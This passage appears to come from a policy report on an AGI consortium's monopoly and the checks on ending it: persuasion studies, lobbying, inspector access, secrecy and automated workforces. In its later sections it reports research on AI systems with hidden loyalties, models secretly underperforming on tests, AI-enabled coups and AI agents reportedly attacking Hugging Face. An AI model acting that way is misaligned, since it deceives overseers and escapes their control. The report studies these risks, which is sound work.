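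A monopoly would also make this kind of bias harder to detect. Finke and Casper separated favouritism from general leniency by comparing models from several companies. Auditors of a consortium would have to compare its model with older or weaker ones. Betley and colleagues changed only the company's name in otherwise identical questions. Their method would still work with a single model if outsiders could question it freely and it did not detect the test.

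### Whether opponents could argue back with AI

The consortium's opponents could use AI too, and the experiments suggest they might not need a frontier model. In the 2025 study, researchers had Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, write at least twelve possible replies at each turn. A second model, trained on earlier conversations, chose the reply most likely to persuade. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

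Training the small model took about 7×10^23 FLOP, according to the study's figures, which is below even MAGIC's limit of 10^24. However, the model that chose the replies was a version of GPT-4o, whose training took an estimated 4×10^25 FLOP. Opponents could not legally train a new model with that much compute under MAGIC's rules, but they could under the 2026 draft treaty, which sets the limit at 10^27. Every model in the study for which Hackenburg and colleagues estimated training compute was below the draft treaty's limit.

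The advantage of a larger model also looks modest. The researchers estimated that ten times as much training computation adds about 1.6 points of persuasion and a hundred times as much adds 3.2. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. On these figures, opponents might match a consortium's hundredfold lead in computation through better tuning. But the estimate comes from models available by May 2025, and AGI might find ways to persuade that have little to do with the number of facts in a conversation.

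Opponents would face a more serious difficulty if they depended on the consortium for their AI. As Hackenburg and colleagues point out, whoever supplies the models can decide which positions the models will argue for, even when everyone has equal access. Current models seem to argue for almost anyone. In the first experiment by Chen and colleagues, the chatbots took the side they were given in every conversation. But a consortium could train its models to refuse requests to campaign against it.

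The consortium's model might also argue less persuasively for the consortium's opponents without refusing to help them. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) found that, in debates on subjective questions, models were more persuasive when they defended positions in line with their existing views, although their arguments against those views tended to be rated higher for quality. The paper leaves open whether more capable models would behave the same way. If they did, a group that used the consortium's own model to campaign for an end to the monopoly could receive well-written arguments that persuaded fewer people.

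*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested whether hearing AI argue both sides helps people judge disputed claims about COVID-19. Of the 68 participants, half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptics. In some sessions, two copies of GPT-4o argued opposite sides. In others, a single copy argued for one answer, which was right half the time. Participants' accuracy rose from 63% to 70% after a debate but fell from 61% to 60% after one-sided advice. The benefit was clear for people with mainstream views, but the smaller difference among sceptics could have been chance.

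The result that makes a monopoly on advice most worrying is that only 49% of people who began with the right answer still gave it after a single adviser argued for the wrong one.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, found much the same in experiments with 507 people. The questions were about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments, and Claude Opus 4.5 supplied the arguments. Accuracy rose from 41% to 58% when two copies of the model debated. With a single adviser, it went from 51% to 49%, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

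The researchers also replaced the human judges with weaker AI models. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's appeared to fall from 85% to 79%. A government that asked an older AI system to judge the consortium's arguments could not count on it to do better than a person.

These studies suggest that the consortium's persuasive power would depend heavily on whether people also heard a capable opponent. In practice, that opponent might have fewer advantages than it had in the studies, where both sides used the same model, had an equal chance to speak, and argued about questions with known answers. The consortium might well have both the stronger model and the larger audience, and whether to renew an exclusive right is partly a question of values.

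### How cheap AI labour changes lobbying

The consortium would have little trouble finding an audience for lobbying, because the officials and legislators who would decide on renewal are few and it would meet many of them in its normal work. None of the persuasion experiments included people like these, who have advisers, party loyalties and long experience of being lobbied, so three established accounts of influence are a better guide to what AI might change.

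The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often obtain regulation that serves their own interests, an outcome now called regulatory capture. A rule that keeps out competitors is worth a great deal to a few firms but costs each consumer very little. The firms therefore have reason to organise and offer politicians money, votes and services, while most consumers have little reason to learn about the rule. Stigler's examples included occupational licensing and truck weight limits, which he linked to the interests of the railways.

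Stigler's firms had to lobby for protection from competitors, whereas the consortium would start with it and only have to keep it. AI could track every relevant debate in every member's parliament, identify wavering legislators and prepare an approach to each. But it would also reduce the cost of organising for everyone else, and in Stigler's account consumers stay quiet because of that cost. A consumer group that could never afford a team of analysts might have the equivalent. Cheap AI could therefore weaken capture if opponents had good access to it, but the consortium could strengthen capture by keeping the best systems for itself.

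In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006), Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff argued that lobbyists give free labour to legislators who already agree with them. This would explain why lobbyists spend much of their time with allies, which makes little sense if they aim to change minds or buy votes. Legislators have more causes than time, and a lobbyist who supplies research, draft text and political intelligence helps them do more for the cause they share. In the paper's model, this help works like a matching grant because it reduces the effort needed to make progress on one issue and can't be used for any other.

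Suppose a legislator's office needs 100 hours of work to prepare a motion to extend the exclusive right. If the consortium contributes three hours for every hour the office spends, the office needs to spend only 25. The legislator can then act on a view she already held but might not have made a priority, while a colleague who wants the monopoly to end gets no such help.

Human lobbyists can help only a limited number of allies in this way. With AI, the consortium could help every friendly legislator in every member state, in the right language and with knowledge of local law. Here too, general access to AI would weaken the consortium's advantage, because a donated draft would be much less useful if every office had a capable AI assistant. The consortium's help would then be valuable mainly for what only it knew about its own systems, which the next section discusses.

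In the third account, set out in a 1999 article and in *Rules for the World* (2004), the political scientists Michael Barnett and Martha Finnemore argued that the secretariats of international organisations can shape what their member states want. Secretariats do this less by arguing for a policy than by classifying problems, defining terms and spreading ideas about what responsible governments do. States tend to defer to them because their staff appear expert and impartial. One of Barnett and Finnemore's cases is the UN refugee agency, which gained influence over who counted as a refugee and when it was acceptable to send people home.

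An AGI consortium would have similar influence over terms such as "safe" and "ready for competition", and members could come to use its definitions long before any vote. Most secretariats are too small to take part in every national debate. One with abundant AI labour could send each ministry a detailed analysis of that country's concerns before every meeting and answer objections the same day. Dijkstra and Debre found that international organisations with large staffs rarely die, and AI could let a consortium with few employees do as much work as one with a large staff. Members would still control the votes and the budget, so this influence would work best on governments without firm views of their own.

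### What AI companies spend on politics now

AI companies already spend heavily on American politics. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million that AI developers and a few key individuals gave to political groups before the November 2026 midterms. Some of these groups are super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on elections, and others do not disclose their donors.

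Direct lobbying costs much less. In the first half of 2026, OpenAI nearly doubled its federal lobbying spending to $2.22 million and Anthropic nearly tripled its own to $3.53 million, according to public filings reported by the Financial Times and cited in digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. Stan's *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (2026) reports that their combined $3.17 million in the second quarter was a record. Older technology companies still spend more. Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) puts Meta's spending at $5.9 million in the third quarter alone, slightly more than OpenAI and Anthropic together spent in the first half of 2026. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* describes an industry-wide spike in that quarter, as the prospect of regulation grew.

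The election money had mixed results. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, tracked the spending for The Intercept and found that the super PACs changed tactics after a backlash from both parties. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of that analysis, *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), the two largest networks, Leading the Future and Public First, spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million supporting or opposing the candidate Alex Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill in New York's legislature. Bores lost, but said the spending had drawn attention to AI as an issue. Only 5% of the super PACs' direct spending went to contested races in the general election. Most of the Republicans they backed lost, as did their biggest bet, in South Carolina, according to Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

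These results suggest that AI money does not simply buy elections, but they come from a divided industry. People connected with OpenAI provided much of Leading the Future's money, while Public First described the November losses as a blow to the industry's campaign against regulation. Under a consortium, no second frontier developer would have the money and motive to fund the other side. Companies that wanted to enter the market might take on that role, as MCI did against AT&T, but the ban would prevent them from earning anything from frontier AI in the meantime.

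Companies also give lawmakers draft bills. In October 2026, Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the bill would not have required evaluators of AI models to hold a licence, and it would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would also have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Anthropic said the wording on state laws was not precise enough and promised to rewrite it.

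A ready-made bill is the kind of free labour Hall and Deardorff described. This one drew criticism within days because a journalist had obtained the text and advocates could compare it with a competing bill. If a consortium sent a different draft to each member's parliament, critics would have more texts to find and compare, although they could use AI for that too.

How much influence the consortium needed would depend on what happened if governments deadlocked at the deadline. It might have to convince only one government with a veto if the monopoly continued by default, but enough governments to pass a renewal or amend the treaty if the monopoly ended by default. A founding rule against lobbying and advertising by the consortium would help in either case, but it would not cover the member governments and contractors that profit from the monopoly and can lobby for themselves.

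## Sole expertise and the judgement of when to end

Even governments that resisted the lobbying would have to judge whether it was safe to lift the ban on outside development. After a long ban, few people could examine the evidence without the consortium's help.

### How the ban removes the people who could check

The consortium's rivals would disappear first, since they would have to close their frontier programmes or work for it as contractors. In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson argue that merging all Western projects into one would leave fewer actors with the technical expertise and the incentive to expose malpractice. A worldwide ban would leave even fewer. A rival has usually run similar experiments, so it can recognise an implausible result, and it may win customers by exposing one. Universities and regulators may have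 some of the knowledge but rarely have as much to gain. Hadshar and Davidson's most worrying example is a secret loyalty, in which an AI system covertly serves one person or faction. They think a single project could probably build in such a loyalty more easily without being noticed.

Most specialists would move to the exclusive developer, and others would retire or change careers. Forethought's 2026 proposal lists easier recruitment of foreign talent and top American researchers among the attractions for the United States. MAGIC's ban on similar work would also stop people who left the consortium from rebuilding expertise outside it. If a tenth of the remaining outside specialists left the field each year and nobody replaced them, about 12% would be left after twenty years.

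Experts who stayed outside the consortium could still experiment with smaller models, and universities could still teach the basic methods. But these experts would lose direct experience of the largest models, including how those models behaved during training and how well the consortium monitored them. After a few generations of models, they might know mainly how the consortium's older systems worked.

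Members would then have to ask the consortium whether it was safe to end its own monopoly. Economists call this information asymmetry, where one side knows something that the other needs and cannot check. It could cause trouble even if the consortium never lied. A director who wrongly advised members to keep the ban would probably never be proven wrong, because nobody would have tried the alternative, but wrongly advising them to lift it might cause a disaster.

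Suppose lifting the ban would be safe in 60 cases out of 100. A perfectly informed and impartial adviser would recommend keeping it in the other 40. Now suppose the consortium knows just as much but also recommends keeping the ban in half of the safe cases. It would warn against lifting the ban 70 times, and 30 of those warnings would be false. Members who understood this bias would still know that 57% of the warnings were true, and with a catastrophe at stake they would probably heed them all. The ban would then stay in place in 70 cases instead of 40. To lift it in the 30 safe cases among them without added risk, members would need someone who could tell the true warnings from the false ones.

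A fixed end date limits the damage, because the consortium has to persuade members to extend the monopoly. If the monopoly ends only when a condition is met, the consortium's doubts about whether it has been met may be enough to prolong the monopoly.

### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

A contract between OpenAI and Microsoft shows how hard such a condition is to work with. When Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, it became the preferred partner for selling some of OpenAI's "pre-AGI technologies". According to The Decoder, a clause from that year let OpenAI cut off Microsoft's access to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI's board determined that the company had achieved AGI.

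OpenAI and Microsoft struggled to define the trigger for their AGI clause. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*), which is too vague for a contract. A 2023 agreement reportedly used a financial test instead, under which AGI would exist only when OpenAI had systems capable of earning the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Profit is easier to measure, but a company might reach that target with useful products that fall well short of AGI.

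Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide when AGI had arrived, and Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare it too early (Fortune, 2025). In June 2025, The Decoder relayed a report that Microsoft was withholding approval of OpenAI's restructuring because it wanted the AGI clause removed.

In October, Microsoft (2025) announced a revised contract that required an independent expert panel to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI and made fewer rights depend on AGI. In February 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a joint statement that the definition of AGI and the process for verifying it had not changed. Two months later, OpenAI (2026) announced new terms under which its payments to Microsoft would continue regardless of technical progress. Willison concluded that the AGI clause was no longer in effect.

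| Right | Terms of October 2025 | Terms of April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products | Through 2032, including models built after AGI | Through 2032 |
| Exclusivity of that licence | Until AGI | None |
| OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |

The October panel would be a poor model for a consortium because, as announced, it could only verify a declaration that OpenAI had already made. That may have suited a contract in which the main fear was that OpenAI would declare AGI too early. But under the 2026 draft treaty, a declaration could bring the deadline forward, so a consortium that wanted more time would have reason not to make one. Members would need a panel that they could call on without waiting for a declaration.

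The draft treaty's expert committee does not clearly meet that need. The draft does not specify who appoints the committee, who may ask it to rule or what evidence it may see. Appointing the committee is not on the list of major decisions, which require two thirds of the votes. If a simple majority were enough, the United States could choose the experts alone, because votes depend on equity and it would hold 52%.

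OpenAI and Microsoft replaced the condition with dates even though Microsoft was unusually well placed to dispute a declaration of AGI. The October terms gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, including models meant only for internal use, and allowed it to pursue AGI independently. One renegotiation, which also settled questions about cloud services and exclusivity, does not prove that such conditions always fail. But consortium members that had given up their own frontier programmes would find it harder than Microsoft to dispute a declaration of AGI.

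### The Atomic Energy Commission's two roles

The US Atomic Energy Commission once controlled nearly all of the country's nuclear knowledge. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave it ownership of fissile material and the plants that produced it. Information about making or using that material was secret from its creation unless the commission decided otherwise. Congress supervised the agency through a joint committee that mostly shared its enthusiasm for nuclear power and relied on the agency for much of its information.

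In 1954 Congress allowed private companies to build and run reactors under licence. It asked the Atomic Energy Commission both to promote the industry and to regulate its safety, so the officials who wanted more reactors also decided whether they were safe. In 1957 the commission published a study by its Brookhaven laboratory, which estimated that a severe reactor accident could kill up to 3,400 people. Brookhaven studied the question again in the mid-1960s and found that accidents at newer, larger reactors could be much worse. The commission withheld those results until 1973, when it released them under pressure from a freedom-of-information request.

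By then, outsiders were openly contesting its judgement. A federal appeals court ruled in 1971 that the commission was failing to apply a new environmental law properly. Small-scale tests in Idaho had also suggested that emergency cooling water might not reach an overheating reactor core. The commission issued interim safety rules in 1971, and the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group founded at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, challenged them at public hearings that began in January 1972. Engineers from the commission's own laboratories testified that they also had doubts. In December 1973 the commission tightened the rules, for example lowering the maximum temperature of the fuel's metal casing from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit.

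Criticism of the double role helped end the commission, but the oil embargo of 1973 probably gave Washington a more urgent reason. President Nixon wanted one agency to run research on all forms of energy, and it made little sense for that agency to license reactors as well. A law passed in October 1974 gave safety regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission and gave research and weapons production to an Energy Research and Development Administration. The old commission closed in January 1975, but the government's monopoly on nuclear weapons continued.

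The commission's critics had several sources of expertise. The agency had paid for much of the nuclear research and training at American universities, and after 1954 reactor makers and electricity companies employed their own engineers. By 1972, opponents could find physicists to read the test reports and laboratory staff to question in public. They could do this without owning a reactor, and outside experts might likewise be able to assess much of an AGI consortium's evidence without training a frontier model. But the nuclear critics could draw on expertise built up over 18 years of private industry, and reactor designs changed far more slowly than AI models do.

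### When AI systems hold the expertise

The laboratory engineers made good witnesses because they understood the tests. Fewer people might understand the consortium's research if AI systems chose most of the experiments and interpreted the results.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI does this part of a researcher's job. It tested 20 models on eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as selecting training data and making a model resist hostile prompts. The models only proposed experiments and drew conclusions, while a separate coding agent, the same in every run, carried the experiments out. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on a single H100, an AI chip. Twenty-four human experts also worked on the problems, with the same coding agent and the same limits. At least two experts attempted each problem, and the best attempt set the human standard.

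The top model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as that standard, so it would need about 17 hours of computing to reach a score that took the expert 40. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so it is clearer that the model leads than by how much. An average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and $9,123 with a human expert. Among frontier models, this kind of efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of the final results, ignoring how much computing the models used, has doubled every 14.6 months throughout.

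Jaffe and Sherburn did not test whether models can choose which problems are worth solving, and their problems came with a quick, reliable way to score progress. When they hid the scoring method on four problems, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell by about half, although with so few problems the drop could be chance. They also classified 540 of the models' solutions and found none with a newly invented component, but the human experts did not invent one either. Models were worse than the strongest experts at judging whether an improvement was real or random variation, which is a serious weakness in a system that might have to assess evidence about safety.

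People also still seem to make the larger decisions. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, examined the risks from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. *rTaste* (2026) notes that METR found no evidence that any of the four relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions. A consortium that worked like these companies would have human experts whom members could question. Questioning them would become less useful if AI took over more of the work. Although members can hire an engineer who leaves the consortium, an AI system stays with whoever holds its weights.

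AI could also make checking cheaper. At a few hundred dollars per run, even a small government could repeat many modest experiments with a model it had permission to use. The treaties would allow this, because 40 hours on an H100 is roughly 10^20 FLOP, thousands of times less than even MAGIC's limit. For questions that small experiments can answer, members might be able to check the consortium more thoroughly than Congress ever checked the Atomic Energy Commission.

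However, the consortium might not give members its best model. Leading laboratories already hold unreleased models stronger than their public ones, and METR needed special access to examine the most capable systems at the four companies. Hadshar and Davidson point out that a single project would not have to sell its most advanced systems to keep up with competitors. A member could therefore be using last year's model to check claims about a much stronger one.

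TasteVal's coding agent, cheating auditor and novelty judge were all Anthropic models, and Anthropic also made the top-scoring model. Jaffe and Sherburn confirmed by hand every case of cheating that the auditor flagged, but this could not catch cases the auditor missed. Opus 5.5 also refused to attempt one of the eight problems. Researchers can currently repeat such checks and tests of favouritism with another company's models, but a monopoly would remove that option.

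### Letting outsiders in

A consortium could address many of these concerns by giving independent experts access to its laboratories. Apollo Research, which tests whether AI systems scheme against their developers, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that evaluators need the same access as employees. Testing a finished model is not enough, because some of the most severe risks may arise while a company is using the model internally, long before release, and these risks depend on the company's procedures as well as on the model.

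Anthropic moved in that direction in October 2026, when it announced employee-like access for a team from METR and said it wanted to close the gap between what evaluators and the company understand (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, gives the main terms. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require redactions in certain categories, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

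These terms are much better than those METR accepted a few months earlier. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve what it published.

Even so, Anthropic redacted much of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but not most of the evidence it had found most informative for them. Anthropic said the information could speed up other AI developers. A ban on rivals would remove the commercial part of that concern, but a consortium could give much the same reason on security grounds. METR added that much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations, which left both its own researchers and Anthropic's significantly uncertain. Readers of such a report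 have to trust METR's judgement, though that is still better than relying only on the developer's word.

OpenAI's programme is narrower. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, named Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first assessors. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), many safety researchers felt the programme fell well short of the employee-like access that chief executive Sam Altman had promised in September. Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before talking in depth with employees who are not on a pre-approved list, and none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

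The assessors' own accounts list further limits. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project whose access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for more access. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive its complete findings. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a larger team of six that will stay for four months. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) reports that Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. But both groups may explain publicly how the restrictions affected their conclusions.

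A rule against publishing results on internal models would be especially damaging in a consortium, because the strongest evidence that AGI had arrived might come from a model that nobody outside could use. Founders could avoid this by guaranteeing inspectors access in the treaty and sending complete reports to every member government. Inspectors would then have firmer rights than any company now offers voluntarily.

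Hadshar and Davidson doubt that such rules would be as reliable as competition. A company with competitors must keep earning its customers' trust, whereas a single project's checks are set by policy and are easier to reverse. Recent history gives them some support. Mowshowitz writes that Altman made his promise in response to Anthropic's, so rivalry helped open OpenAI to inspectors. Public alarm also contributed, because OpenAI's AI agents had recently attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An incident at a consortium could cause similar alarm, but there would be no competitor to offer inspectors better terms.

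Today's evaluators examine whether a company's own models and safeguards are safe. Members deciding whether to lift the ban under a sunset condition would instead need to know whether other developers could build equally powerful systems safely. With full access to the consortium, members could learn how dangerous such systems might be, but not how competent or careful those developers were.

### Who would train the inspectors

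Independent inspection also requires people who know what to look for, and a competitive industry currently trains many of them. TasteVal's human experts had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Nvidia, Microsoft Research and the University of Oxford. METR has compared practices at four frontier companies. Twenty years into a monopoly, nearly everyone with equivalent experience would be a current or former employee of the consortium.

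*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes a board of technical experts for an AGI project run by the US government. Congress would give the board legal power to approve or reject key decisions, such as training a new model. A dedicated team would estimate the risk of catastrophe separately from those responsible for managing it, and technical staff could raise objections anonymously through a representative. These measures could work well while many experts had experience outside the project. Later, the board might have to recruit from the staff it was supposed to oversee.

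Jobs at the consortium could also tempt inspectors. Mowshowitz relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. OpenAI's rules for assessors include cooling-off periods. If an industry has several developers, an evaluator who has to avoid one for a while can work for another. If the consortium were the only frontier employer, a strict cooling-off rule could shut former inspectors out of the most advanced work, which might discourage good people from becoming inspectors.

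Members could train their own experts at universities and public laboratories. The Atomic Energy Commission trained experts this way, though it didn't mean to create critics. The experiments in TasteVal suggest that people can practise important research skills on a single chip. But Jaffe and Sherburn acknowledge that this is far below the scale of frontier development, so inspectors would also need regular time inside the consortium. MAGIC's ban on people doing similar work after they leave would then need an exception for inspection. Under the 2026 draft treaty, a member's public laboratory could train a model above the limit to give inspectors experience, but only if the consortium they would be inspecting approved.

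## Security powers and an automated workforce

Even if inspectors convinced members that the exclusive right should end, governments would still have to make the consortium comply. They would need to locate every copy of the model weights, control the computers that could run them, and find insiders who would cooperate. The consortium's security rules and its use of AI workers could make this harder.

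### Secrecy that keeps out inspectors

A thief who copied the weights would get a finished model without paying to train it. The theft could give dangerous abilities to people who would misuse them, and it would also end the monopoly in practice. The consortium would have both a public-spirited and a selfish reason to guard the weights. If it refused to let inspectors in, outsiders could not easily tell whether it was protecting the public or its monopoly.

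Forethought's *AGI and World Government* warns that states outside a leading project might steal its weights or attack its facilities if they feared it was becoming a world government. This danger would grow as the consortium became more powerful, and so would its case for secrecy.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how secrecy could prevent auditors from discovering whether a model has a hidden loyalty. Auditors may need access to the model's training data or internal workings, which a developer could refuse on grounds of safety, national security or intellectual property. Developers might also hide the most dangerous capabilities from most of their own employees, while senior leaders demand unmonitored access. MAGIC's separate compartments would make this easier, because few employees would know what the others were doing. Its prison terms for leaks could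 also deter whistleblowers.

Security and inspection do not always conflict. Inspectors can test a model on the consortium's own computers without taking the weights away. Members would also need to know how many chips the consortium had, which models it was using and who could give them instructions, but little of that would help a thief build a rival system. Some security controls would also help members. Davidson and colleagues want information security that holds even against senior executives, so that leaders cannot secretly alter a model or use a version without safeguards.

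The harder problem is who decides what counts as sensitive. Anthropic's redactions showed that even METR, with its unusually good access, did not have the final say. Member governments would have a stronger claim than METR because they would own the project. But any of the nine governments could leak a secret shared with them all, and the consortium could raise that objection, with some justification, to almost any request.

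### Judging who has broken the ban

The consortium would probably have the best tools for detecting violations of the ban. Some disputes would depend on technical questions, such as whether several small training runs were parts of one large run. A government that had closed its own frontier programme would be tempted to ask the consortium to settle these questions, even though the consortium would benefit if a potential competitor were found guilty.

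Even an accurate monitoring system would leave a lot to the judgement of whoever ran it. Suppose 200 laboratories train large models and two of them secretly break the ban. A system that catches 90% of violators and wrongly flags 5% of honest laboratories would produce about 12 accusations, about 10 of them false. Whoever chose which cases to pursue could be strict with likely competitors and lenient with everyone else.

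Preparing for the end of the monopoly could also look like cheating. A country that expected the ban to lapse would be wise to build data centres, recruit researchers and practise on models just under the limit, but a country planning to violate the ban in secret would do much the same. If the consortium treated all such preparations as suspicious, it could stop a substitute from emerging before the deadline.

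Davidson and colleagues expect a leading project to have similar temptations even without a formal role in enforcement. It might lobby for restrictions on competitors on national security grounds, or sabotage their training runs with cyberattacks. Davidson and colleagues consider sabotage risky for the attacker, and more likely if a government supported it or nobody could trace it. A consortium that helped enforce the ban could more simply ask a member to raid a competitor's laboratory.

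Members could avoid much of this by giving the job to a separate inspectorate, as the United States did when it took nuclear licensing away from the Atomic Energy Commission. Closing a laboratory would still require national police and courts, so a false accusation could succeed only with some government's cooperation. An independent agency could count chips and measure electricity use without a frontier model of its own. It would have more trouble judging whether a small model had become dangerous, and such cases would become more common as algorithms improved.

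### Cyber defence and the restricted release of Mythos

Members might also depend on the consortium to protect their computer networks. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it chose which organisations would get the model first. The model was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Anthropic gave the selected organisations access through its Project Glasswing programme so that they could repair their systems before attackers had anything similar.

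Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and mentions more than 40 other organisations with access. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that these partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June. The company then added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, each of which had to meet its security requirements. For most partners, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

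Anthropic had a good reason to limit access, because the same skill helps attackers. It said that neither it nor, to its knowledge, anyone else had yet developed safeguards strong enough for a general release. Still, limiting access gave a private company a large say in which banks, hospitals and power companies could prepare first. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported that organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access.

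The European Commission was among those waiting for access. Schaefer (2026), in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*, reported in May that the Commission had sought access for weeks and held four or five meetings with the company without success, although top American banks already had the model. One researcher suggested that Anthropic might have wanted only the best outside testers and the smallest risk of leaks. The decision was not entirely Anthropic's, since the White House opposed wider access. In September, the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Mythos 5, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). The delay was three months, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026).

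Competition made the wait less serious. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reports that OpenAI wrote to the Commission to offer its own cybersecurity model and began contacting EU member states while Anthropic was under pressure over Mythos. Whether the offer influenced Anthropic is unclear. Anthropic also expected many other companies to have comparable models within six to twelve months, so any advantage for its partners would be brief. A ban on outside development would remove the competing offer and could make the advantage last as long as the monopoly.

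Access has remained restricted since the first release. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that the latest version is available to vetted cyberdefenders and life scientists through trusted access programmes. A consortium might have equally good reasons for vetting its users, and it could gain influence from the vetting without threatening anyone. A government considering a vote against renewal would know that its banks and hospitals were waiting for access to the next release.

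Cyber defence could also expose a member's plans. To protect a ministry's network, a model has to find weaknesses in the ministry's software. If the consortium operated the model, the consortium might learn how to break in, and officials preparing to take over a data centre would be working on computers that it monitored. A government could avoid this by running its own copy, but it would then hold the weights, which the consortium would probably forbid on security grounds. A treaty rule that gave every member the same tools at the same time would prevent favouritism but would not solve this problem.

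### Workers who do not resign

AI workers could weaken a different check, the need for human cooperation. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar study how one person or a small group might use advanced AI to seize control of a state. They point out that even dictators rely on soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom may refuse. In October 1973, for example, President Nixon ordered his attorney general to fire the prosecutor investigating Watergate. The attorney general and his deputy both resigned instead. The next official in line obeyed, but the public outcry led to the appointment of a new prosecutor.

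AI systems loyal to one leader or a small group could replace such people. Davidson and colleagues do not expect this to happen by default, because there will be pressure to make AI follow the law. They worry that leaders will want obedient systems for ordinary reasons, that rules for AI will be vague where laws and orders conflict, and that an emergency will cut short the debate. In one of their scenarios, a company replaces its senior engineers with AI that follows any legal instruction, after managers argue that further ethical limits would reduce productivity.

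The end of a consortium could produce this kind of conflict. Suppose the board says the interim treaty continues until members agree on a successor, while several governments say it has lapsed. AI workers trained to obey the board's lawful instructions would have to interpret the disputed treaty, perhaps using only information from the board. Human employees, by contrast, could call their own governments, read the newspapers or consult a lawyer.

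Researchers need powerful models to do their work today, but a project that had automated its research could also restrict its most capable models to its leaders. Davidson and colleagues warn that the leaders could then hide how capable their systems were, for instance by having a model secretly loyal to them do badly on tests. They consider the danger significantly higher when only one frontier project exists, partly because important institutions would rely on it as their only supplier.

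The same paper roughly estimates how large an AI workforce might be, assuming that by 2030 the largest AI company could perform 10^23 operations per second. Estimates for a human brain range from 10^13 to 10^17. If AI used each operation as efficiently as a brain does, the company could run between 1 million and 10 billion copies of the AI at once. Each could work all 8,760 hours of the year, almost five times as long as an average American worker. The range is enormous and brain-level efficiency is an assumption, but even the low estimate is far more than the staff of any international organisation.

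A consortium's leaders could defeat a sunset clause without overthrowing a government, just by continuing to work after the deadline. With a human workforce, they would have to persuade thousands of people to stay in jobs that might no longer be legal. Some employees would probably tell outsiders what was happening, and members could prosecute their own citizens, recall seconded officials and stop paying salaries. These measures would have little effect on AI workers.

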